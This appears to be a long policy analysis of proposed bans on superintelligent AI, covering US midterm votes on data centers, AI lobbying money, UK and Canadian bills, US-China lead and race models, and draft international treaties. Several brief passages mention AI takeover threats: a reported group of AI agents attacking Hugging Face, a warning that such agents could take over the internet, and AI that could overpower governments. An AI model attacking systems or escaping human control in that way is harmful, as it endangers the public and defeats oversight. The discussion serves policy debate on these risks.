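Local votes on data centers were far more one-sided. On 3 November, voters in ten states favored new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local votes, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), though other trackers give slightly different totals. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. In Ohio, the cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centers outright, with 76 and 77 percent of the vote. Many other measures were milder, such as a 25-megawatt cap on a facility's power demand or a limit lasting 180 days.

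These places aren't a random sample of the country. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organized. But the opposition is broad: in an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent of respondents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed building data centers in their communities, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

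Several Democrats won after making opposition to data centers a central campaign issue. Sherrod Brown took an Ohio Senate seat from Jon Husted, by 50 percent to 45.1 percent, after calling him "the face of data centers", according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship while calling for an immediate moratorium on data centers. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, also wanted a pause on developing AI models, as did El-Sayed in the same state. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, also won House seats, but their record is of regulating AI rather than halting it.

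It is unclear how much AI contributed to these wins. Trump's approval was about 38 percent in early exit polls, and Democrats won nearly everywhere that was competitive. Texas governor Greg Abbott lost to Hinojosa even though he had announced before the election that the state would stop issuing data center permits. In the August survey, opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This correlation is suggestive, but it can't show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

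### Whether opposing data centers means supporting a ban

In March, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the New York Democrat, proposed a data center moratorium bill. It is a good test because it joins opposition to data centers with fear of advanced AI. Its findings include warnings of human extinction. The draft covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with very dense server racks or liquid cooling. The 20-megawatt threshold is close to the 25-megawatt caps that many towns adopted.

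However, most of the conditions for resuming construction have nothing to do with superintelligence. Besides requiring federal approval of AI products, Congress would have to ensure that new data centers didn't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, that they created union jobs, and that nearby communities could reject them. It would also have to adopt policies to prevent job losses from AI. Those conditions could fully satisfy a voter who cares about noise and power bills, even if frontier development continued.

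Many opponents of data centers seem to be that kind of voter. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports a similar result from another poll, with 14 percent naming negative views of AI itself as their top concern. But exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) show that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose local data centers. Distrust of AI may therefore lie behind some of the complaints about water and noise, even though most opponents don't give it as their reason.

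The moratorium would also do much less than a ban. Companies could keep training more capable models in the data centers they already have, though they would eventually run short of computing power. Local limits do even less, because a developer can build in another state. That would satisfy a town that didn't want a data center, but it wouldn't help prevent superintelligence.

Even Ocasio-Cortez, the data center bill's lead sponsor in the House, has treated data centers and a halt to AI as separate issues. When Axios asked possible presidential candidates about Sanders's idea of halting AI, her chief of staff pointed out that she was leading the data center bill and declined to comment on halting the technology, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). That was in August, before Sanders had announced his superintelligence bill, and she may have changed her mind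 since. But if a politician this hostile to the industry would not endorse a halt, the 40 local victories can't be counted as support for one. They are better seen as places where a campaign for a ban might find recruits.

### Campaign money

Two networks did much of the campaign spending focused on AI. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. It received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which reviewed federal election filings. Public First, which is unconnected with Politico's pollster of the same name, wants stricter rules. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million when Scripps reported, half of it from Anthropic.

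Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed (85 percent) had won when NDTV Profit published *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59 percent) won.

Leading the Future's win rates are misleading because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The network and a closely linked group spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump carried by 18 points in 2024.

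Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. They put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, as summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a June primary for a House seat. It spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the gap between the two groups' spending doesn't explain his loss.

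The victory also hurt the winners. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. The network also spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Legislators who remember Bores might still keep quiet about AI, an effect that wouldn't appear in election results.

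Neither network supports a ban. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat and one of Public First's main beneficiaries, promises transparency, accountability and technical standards. Irreplaceable does want a halt, but its seven-figure campaign costs less than a sixth of what Public First spent. AI money is on both sides of the fight over regulation, but Anthropic's would probably join OpenAI's against a ban, since Amodei opposes stopping development.

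Investors have reasons to oppose a ban too. The midterm results unsettled investors who see data center construction as a pillar of the wider US economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. A halt to frontier development would threaten far more of that investment than a few dozen local limits would. If share prices fell sharply when a ban began to look likely, many people with retirement savings would lose money, and some of the 68 percent who supported the Sanders-Casar proposal might reconsider. Nobody knows how many would, because the people polled haven't experienced such a loss.

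### Why a majority may not be enough

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of why popular measures fail. A small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. The political scientist James Q. Wilson observed that laws that impose costs on an industry for the public's benefit sometimes pass anyway, typically when a skilled advocate takes up the cause and a scandal or disaster has angered people.

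Data centers are a case where the public had the advantage. People who live near a proposed site bear the noise and the strain on the water supply, so they have a strong reason to organize, and local ballot measures let them make law without persuading a legislature. Technology companies and their allies lost nearly every vote, even though they outspent their opponents by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance reported by Capital B.

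Supporters of a ban can't use the same route, because the United States has no national referendum. They have to go through legislatures, where opposition to data centers has had weaker results. In March, lawmakers in about a dozen states were considering construction bans, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found little sign that the strictest bills would advance. In Congress, Leading the Future can block a ban without winning over the public, as long as it has enough senators to sustain a filibuster.

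Congress can act on public anger when the demand is modest. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, direct federal energy regulators to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. Seventy-three votes would be more than enough to override a veto. But the bill addresses electricity costs and would not restrict what AI companies can train.

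A regulator might get some of the same momentum. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress will now fear going against voters more than they fear pro-AI spending. He was talking about safeguards and regulation, which voters prefer to a ban and which Public First would pay to defend. Supporters of a ban would need many more people who would vote against a senator for opposing one, and this year's incidents have not yet produced them. The share of Americans who told Reuters and Ipsos that AI is having a negative effect on society rose only from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, even though Coxon's warning and the industry's own calls for a slowdown came in between. Wilson's account does not rule out that a worse incident, with visible victims, would move opinion much faster.

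## A ban by Western countries without China

The United States and its allies could ban advanced AI development together, or the allies could ban it alone. President Trump is unlikely to sign a ban before he leaves office in January 2029, so only the allies could adopt one soon, and campaigners in Britain and Canada want them to. But most of the leading AI companies are American, so a ban without the United States would do much less than a joint one.

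### The campaigns in Britain and Canada

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also wanted him to pursue an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The bill would oblige the government to seek a global ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

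ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill. Its draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The Sanders-Casar bill instead compares AI with humans. GPT-6 Astra would probably fall outside ControlAI's definition even if it matched human reasoning.

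However, the draft would also outlaw some steps toward superintelligence. Deliberately making a model materially better at autonomous hacking would be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Automating AI research would also be a crime if the AI influenced the aims or methods of the work and no person had approved them before each major stage. This rule on research is clearer than what Ro Khanna has offered for his ban on self-improving AI, although a company could comply by having managers approve everything they were shown. These provisions would restrict much of what frontier developers already do.

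The government said the bill was not the right approach and is exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Backbench bills rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would stall around its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. The main obstacle to a British ban is that the prime minister doesn't want one. If he did, it would face fewer obstacles than an American ban, because he has a majority in the Commons and nobody could veto it.

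On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI came closer to building itself without human control. He proposes a "Manchester Compact", set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which countries would agree on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from bad actors. He hopes the G20 will sign it in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The compact would not forbid companies to build AI above some level of capability, though a strict reading of human control might rule out fully automated AI research.

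More British legislators support regulation than a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Britain, which calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems, has over 100 supporters in Parliament, and Sobel puts the coalition at more than 125. One of them, the Welsh MP Ben Lake, secured the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber, for 19 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports that he planned to call for binding rules and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". That month, a Commons select committee recommended a regulator that could pause high-risk training and prohibit companies from deploying a system, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Such a regulator could halt a dangerous project even if Parliament never banned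 superintelligence.

In Canada, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence internationally. Several MPs and senators have signed it, including one on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs. At a House of Commons committee hearing, the campaign also asked for a ban on building superintelligence in Canada.

The Canadian government is less ambitious. Asked whether AI poses an existential risk, AI Minister Evan Solomon said only that the government takes "all the risks seriously", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a "technology stability board", modeled on the international body that monitors the financial system. The board would evaluate models before companies released them, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working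 with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI. For example, companies may not use it to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, and governments may not use it to give citizens social scores. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that these requirements apply to a model if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic.

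Crossing this compute threshold brings duties, not a prohibition. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, which might deter some releases. But the act doesn't forbid anyone to train superintelligence, and a company that never offered its model in Europe could avoid most of these duties. Turning the act into a ban would require new legislation, approved by the European Parliament and most member governments. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has instead talked about cooperating with Canada and others on evaluating models, early warnings and AI security.

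### Whether the allies could make Washington stop

If the allies banned superintelligence without the United States, Google might have to move some work out of London, where its AI division, Google DeepMind, is based, but OpenAI and Anthropic could still do their most advanced work in California. The ban would slow development at the frontier only if the allies could put pressure on the United States.

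Western countries have one very strong means of slowing AI development without China's cooperation, which is their control over the machines used to make advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make the chips that Nvidia designs and most American AI companies train on. If the Netherlands stopped exporting the machines and servicing those already sold, chipmakers would struggle to expand production and eventually to maintain it. But this would take a long time to affect AI development, because companies could keep training on the chips they already had.

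Washington could also retaliate quickly. ASML builds the light sources for these machines in San Diego, and the United States claims the right to control exports of foreign equipment that contains enough American technology. Washington has already used its influence to get the Dutch to keep these machines from China. If the Dutch government imposed the same controls on exports to the United States, it would risk tariffs, the loss of parts for ASML, and damage to its own security arrangements. Taiwan depends on American support even more.

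American AI gives Washington another source of leverage over its allies. In June 2026, the United States blocked foreign access to Anthropic's latest models, Mythos and Fable, over security concerns. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney responded that countries should "build out and diversify" (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*). He wanted allies to have more AI of their own, and that goal gives them a reason to avoid a ban.

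An ally that tried to cut off American AI companies would therefore be taking a large risk for an uncertain result. Allies have so far taken much milder steps. In September, Canada, Germany and 18 other countries proposed exploring an international institution to set standards and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). A British or Canadian ban would do little to stop superintelligence while Washington was opposed, but it might still help by giving a future American president a working law to copy and partners who had already accepted the drawbacks of a ban.

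### The fear that China would build it first

If the United States joined, a ban would stop most frontier AI companies. The main objection is that Chinese developers would continue. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits altogether or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic argues in a policy paper that the countries leading in AI can shape its rules, and that China's Communist Party is the regime most able to use AI to entrench authoritarian rule. In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) urged the United States and its allies to keep as large a lead as possible.

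China's absence would defeat a Western ban only if Chinese developers kept going, could reach superintelligence without Western help, and would produce a worse outcome than American companies would. Supporting the last claim requires explaining what China would gain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes American policy for moving from a general worry about the misuse of AI to a fear that China would get "unspecified advantages" by reaching human-level AI first. The complaint is reasonable, but a government with much better AI could plausibly gain a lot, for instance in cyberattacks and surveillance. The size of the danger is uncertain, but it's hard to argue that there is none.

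### How far ahead American companies are

China's best models trail American ones by "several months or more", according to Brookings, a Washington think tank, which based this on tests of math, reasoning, coding and long tasks that models carry out on their own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It measured how long Chinese models took to match the best American score on an index that combines many tests.

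These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, so they miss any that a company keeps private. People sometimes use the gap between the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones instead, since many leading open-weight models are Chinese. This measure is less direct, because it would leave out a stronger Chinese model whose developer had not released its weights.

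The American lead is much larger in computing power than on tests. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites and The Decoder reports. Chinese developers have more computing power than these figures suggest, because they also smuggle American chips into China and use American chips in data centers abroad. They have stayed close on tests partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. If they had to make the same advances by themselves, they might trail by more than the seven months that tests show.

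### How long the lead would last

Suppose that Western companies stop all frontier training with a lead of $L$ months. Their rival then advances at $v$ times the speed at which the frontier was moving before. The lead lasts for

$$T = \frac{L}{v}$$

If the rival continues at full speed, $v = 1$ and the lead lasts $L$ months, so a seven-month lead disappears in seven months. If the rival depended on Western models and chips and slows to half speed without them, the lead lasts $2L$, or 14 months.

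Chinese developers may progress faster in the first few months than the half-speed case assumes. Distillation helps a developer catch up with an existing model, and a ban would leave the existing American models in use unless it also withdrew them. Chinese developers could keep distilling those models until they caught up, and only then would they have no better model to learn from. A shortage of chips would slow them from the start, but only if the West actually cut off the supply.

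It also matters how far away superintelligence is. If Western companies would have needed another $S$ months to build it, their rival would need

$$\frac{L + S}{v}$$

months after the ban began. Take an invented figure of 24 months for $S$, and a seven-month lead. With no ban, Western companies build superintelligence in 24 months. With a ban, a rival at full speed builds it in 31 months, and a rival at half speed in 62. A ban could therefore delay superintelligence by more than three years and still result in China building it first. People who mainly fear the technology will notice the delay, while people who mainly fear Beijing will notice who gets there. (Constant speeds are a simplification. If AI increasingly automates AI research, the rival would get faster as it went along.)

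This applies most directly to a halt on all frontier training. If the West banned only superintelligence, American companies could keep improving their models up to the legal limit, and the lead would not start shrinking until they reached that limit.

Slowing AI development would give up less of the lead than banning it. If the West slowed to a fraction $w$ of its former speed, the gap would close at $v - w$ instead of the rival's full speed $v$, and it wouldn't close at all if the rival were no faster than the West. If the rival moved at half the West's former speed, American companies could also drop to half speed and stay just as far ahead. This helps explain why Amodei combines his call for a slower pace with "holding the line on export controls".

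### Whether export controls could extend it

The United States introduced broad export controls in October 2022 to slow China's progress in AI, partly by limiting its access to advanced chips. The effect of the controls is hard to isolate. Brookings attributes Chinese companies' shortage of computing power partly to the controls and partly to a lack of capital. Even Alibaba, one of the largest of these companies, plans to invest only about $53 billion in AI over three years.

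Export controls have not stopped Chinese companies from getting close to the American frontier. In early 2025, DeepSeek came near the performance of American frontier models in some respects, at lower cost. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that this made the controls even more important. But DeepSeek's results also showed that a capable company could do a lot with limited resources, so it would be unwise to assume that $v$ would fall to a half.

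Anthropic is more hopeful about tighter controls. Its paper, as quoted by the news site HODL FM, says that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they closed the gaps in enforcement and curbed distillation. A rival moving at half speed would take two to four years to close a lead of that size. However, in Anthropic's scenario, American companies keep developing AI while the controls hold China back. The controls would help much less if a ban took effect before the lead had grown.

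A ban might also make the export controls harder to keep. If American AI companies stopped training new frontier models, Nvidia would lose some domestic demand and have a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China. A Western ban could therefore increase chip sales to China unless it included an export bar like the one in Sanders's data-center moratorium.

### A halt that depends on what China does

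Congress could reduce the risk by writing a law under which the halt ended if Chinese developers came too close. Strictly, that would be a pause. The law would have to allow time for restarting. If American companies needed $r$ months to reassemble their teams and resume training, they would have to begin no later than

$$\frac{L}{v} - r$$

months into the halt to avoid falling behind. With a seven-month lead and three months to restart, that gives four months against a rival at full speed and 11 months against one at half speed. Four months isn't long for safety research, and is less than the six months that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023.

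A ban without China would also require American intelligence agencies to notice China's progress in time, which depends on how well they could detect secret training. If they missed it, the lead over China might be gone before the ban ended. If they were too quick to raise the alarm, AI companies would have a strong incentive to encourage them, because a single alarming report about China would let the companies resume development.

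Alternatively, the law could take effect only once China adopted a matching one. This would fully answer the objection, and Amodei and Demis Hassabis both seem open to such terms. But advanced AI development would continue until China agreed, so this would no longer be a ban by the West alone.

### Whether the lead is worth having

Supporters of a ban also question whether anyone would benefit from winning the AI race. "No company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control," Sobel told the Commons. He compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". If he is right, building a superintelligence wouldn't give China or the United States control of the world, because neither would control the superintelligence.

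Amodei thinks that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. If he's right, it matters a great deal whether a careful or a careless company develops advanced AI first. But he doesn't claim that companies are careful enough now. In his September essay, he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July could take over the entire internet. If American companies can't yet prevent that, their lead is less reassuring than the objection assumes.

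It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that a Western ban is therefore safe.

If China went on to build an uncontrollable superintelligence, the ban would only delay the disaster. The delay would help only if someone used it to reduce the risk. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce it, and he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for such work, so Western researchers could learn a lot even without new models. But the Chinese developers building superintelligence would have to adopt what those researchers found.

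Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever built it, should therefore want the delay, since they would see no benefit in keeping the lead. Someone who accepts Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go very badly, and who expects Chinese companies to be less careful than American ones, can reasonably prefer to stay ahead. Both would find a Western ban much more attractive if there were a good chance that China would stop too.

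The American lead also affects how long a ban would survive politically. Suppose a new president signed one in early 2029, with American companies seven months ahead. On the assumptions above, Chinese models would catch up between autumn 2029 and spring 2030, well before the midterm elections in November 2030. Members of Congress who had voted for the ban would have to defend it while Chinese companies sold better models than American companies could legally build.

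## Whether the United States and China would agree to a global ban

A Western ban looks risky mainly because China could carry on. Under a global ban China would stop too, but the United States and China would both have to agree to it, since most frontier development takes place there. The usual argument that they won't is that each would gain by racing ahead while the other held back, so neither will hold back. Whether that is right depends on how much each government thinks it would gain by winning.

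### Two models of the race

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraining AI development and racing. Each country scores 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. The argument depends on how much a country scores for winning, which means racing while its rival holds back.

| A country's choice | Score if the rival shows restraint | Score if the rival races |
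|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 0 |
| Racing, if winning is worth 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Racing, if fear of losing control cuts that to 2 | 2 | 1 |

If winning is worth 4, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and score 1, though both would have scored 3 by holding back. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, promises do little to prevent a race, because each country would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

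Now suppose both governments fear that they would lose control of what they built, so that winning is worth only 2. Restraint becomes the best response to restraint, while racing is still the best response to racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If a country puts the chance of its rival's restraint at $p$, its expected scores are

$$\text{restraint: } 3p + 0(1-p) = 3p$$

$$\text{racing: } 2p + 1(1-p) = 1 + p$$

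Restraint is better when $3p > 1 + p$, which means when $p > \tfrac{1}{2}$.

In an assurance game, two governments that both feared superintelligence might still race to build it if each thought the other probably would. Communication, such as a hotline or an exchange of visits, would be enough to prevent this if it made each government more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk achieves nothing unless it leads to penalties. If a cheater would be caught with probability $q$ and would then lose $c$, cheating on a restrained rival is worth $4 - qc$, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once $qc > 1$. Strong enough enforcement therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

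People who think superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, would prefer restraint even without assurance that the rival would hold back. The assurance game scores racing alongside a rival at 1 and being left behind at 0, but they would score both at 0. Restraint would then be worth $3p$ and racing at most $2p$, where $p$ is the chance that the rival also holds back, so restraint would be better however small that chance was.

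### Which game the two governments think they are in

People who take the danger of advanced AI seriously disagree about whether each side would gain by cheating on a pause. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes a warning from Anthropic that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continued while others paused could inherit the lead. This describes a prisoner's dilemma. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, call the race "lose-lose" and the incentive to cheat illusory in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

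A treaty, though, depends on what the two presidents believe. Trump's statements mostly fit the prisoner's dilemma, because they describe a large prize and a manageable risk, which would give him little reason to stop development. In September he said that whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins overall. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful handling, and said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

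Xi sounded more worried. He told Trump the same day that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is weak evidence that China is in an assurance game, though the statement is consistent with one. Beijing has used nearly the same phrase since its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, and Chinese companies have kept building more capable models. Xi also risks nothing by calling for coordination while Trump is ruling out global limits.

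Goldstein thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to blunt the American advantage, and is unlikely to join a pause. But the same motive could lead China to support a global halt, since it would stop the American lead from growing. A halt would also keep China in second place while it lasted, just when Beijing is trying to catch up in computing power. It's hard to tell from outside which of these considerations would matter most to Xi. The United States would have to give up a lead that it expects to be valuable, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

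The prediction that China would never agree to a ban on superintelligence may turn out to be true, but it is untested because neither president has proposed one. Of the two, only the American president publicly rejects international limits.

### What they have agreed so far

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

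The US and Chinese governments published the same terms in different words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". The difference matters for a ban on superintelligence because a treaty would need a definition both sides accepted, and the US government currently uses the word broadly enough to cover every chatbot.

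On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said he wanted to avoid misunderstandings between two systems that would keep competing. Sharing test methods would be useful for a treaty, because inspectors from both countries would need a common way to judge what a model can do.

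Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the version Rediff quotes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This extends a 2024 understanding that AI should not control nuclear weapons. A less reliable source, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports that the leaders agreed on general guardrails for AI safety, which may be a looser description of the same promise.

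The military agreement restricts how governments use AI but does not limit how capable companies can make it, so both countries could build superintelligence without breaking the agreement. The incident channel was still unfinished in Shenzhen, two months after the announcement. Officials expected to settle the details in the following days, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

Washington tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance reported, and Bessent said afterward that restrictions would continue. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said the leaders focused on farm trade because both sides may want to start with something easy and build trust, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He considers AI and chip controls more contentious.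 Trump and Xi expect to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### China's proposals and the United Nations

China has proposed its own plans for governing AI internationally, but they are mostly about who gets to use it. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference there a year later, Xi promoted open-source AI, offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, The Daily Jagran reported.

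These plans would create institutions where countries could also discuss safety, but in other respects they conflict with a ban. A treaty would have to keep the means of building superintelligence away from countries that hadn't joined, whereas Beijing is offering to spread models that anyone can download and modify. Many developing countries would probably find the Chinese offer more attractive, and China would lose some of the goodwill it is gaining if it joined the United States in restricting their access.

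The UN Security Council held a briefing on AI in September 2026. The briefing created no obligations, but the Council can impose them on every UN member, including countries that never signed a treaty. The United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it couldn't force them to make a deal. If they reached one themselves, the Council could extend it to other countries.

### The main treaty drafts

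Campaigners have been writing treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing any system that used more than an agreed amount of computing power, and negotiations to create an agency to enforce it. Andrea Miotti now runs ControlAI, the group behind the British superintelligence bill.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed. Countries that joined would promise not to build superintelligence and accept limits on training, chips and research, with inspections to check compliance. Any country could join, but the Executive Council in charge would initially have only two members, the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the technical staff. The council could also amend the treaty without the other parties' consent, so the United States and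 China could change the rules that a country like France or India had agreed to.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a different version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected countries, and it decides most questions by majority. This is fairer to other countries, but a majority could outvote the United States and China. Those two governments, whose agreement is indispensable, therefore seem more likely to accept the two-member council.

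Under the MIRI draft, a country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centers. The consensus rule would let the United States or China block a finding against itself, because the articles on voting and disputes contain no exception for a council member under suspicion. The other could then take protective actions on its own judgment, which the draft permits, or give up on the treaty.

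A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a formula that Scher and colleagues took from existing arms treaties. Their other conditions go well beyond those treaties. Before leaving, a country would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment, and other countries could still use force if it later tried to build superintelligence. These conditions would stop anyone from joining for a few years and then leaving to race. They would also make governments far more afraid to sign, because a government that came to regret the treaty could not regain its earlier position.

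The draft's closing articles don't specify how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect. In practice it would need both the United States and China. In the United States, a formal treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, the same share needed to override a veto. Those votes would be easier to win for a treaty that a Republican president had negotiated than for a ban he had vetoed. Congress would probably also have to pass a law to enforce the treaty's limits against private companies.

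Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for all this does not exist, and they outline stages that could lead up to it. The United States and China would first jointly renounce certain uses of AI, including the first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential annual reports on the most consequential systems and give advance notice of major training runs. Only then would binding limits follow. The military promise and the incident channel resemble parts of the first two stages, so the two governments have taken a few of the easiest steps. Advance notice of training runs would be a better sign, because it would be the first measure to give each side information about the other's frontier development.

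### LeCun's jet engines

In June 2026 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama promoted an essay by Miotti, which brought the idea of a treaty to people outside AI circles. In September, Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects that such a ban would be like banning jet engines in 1920.

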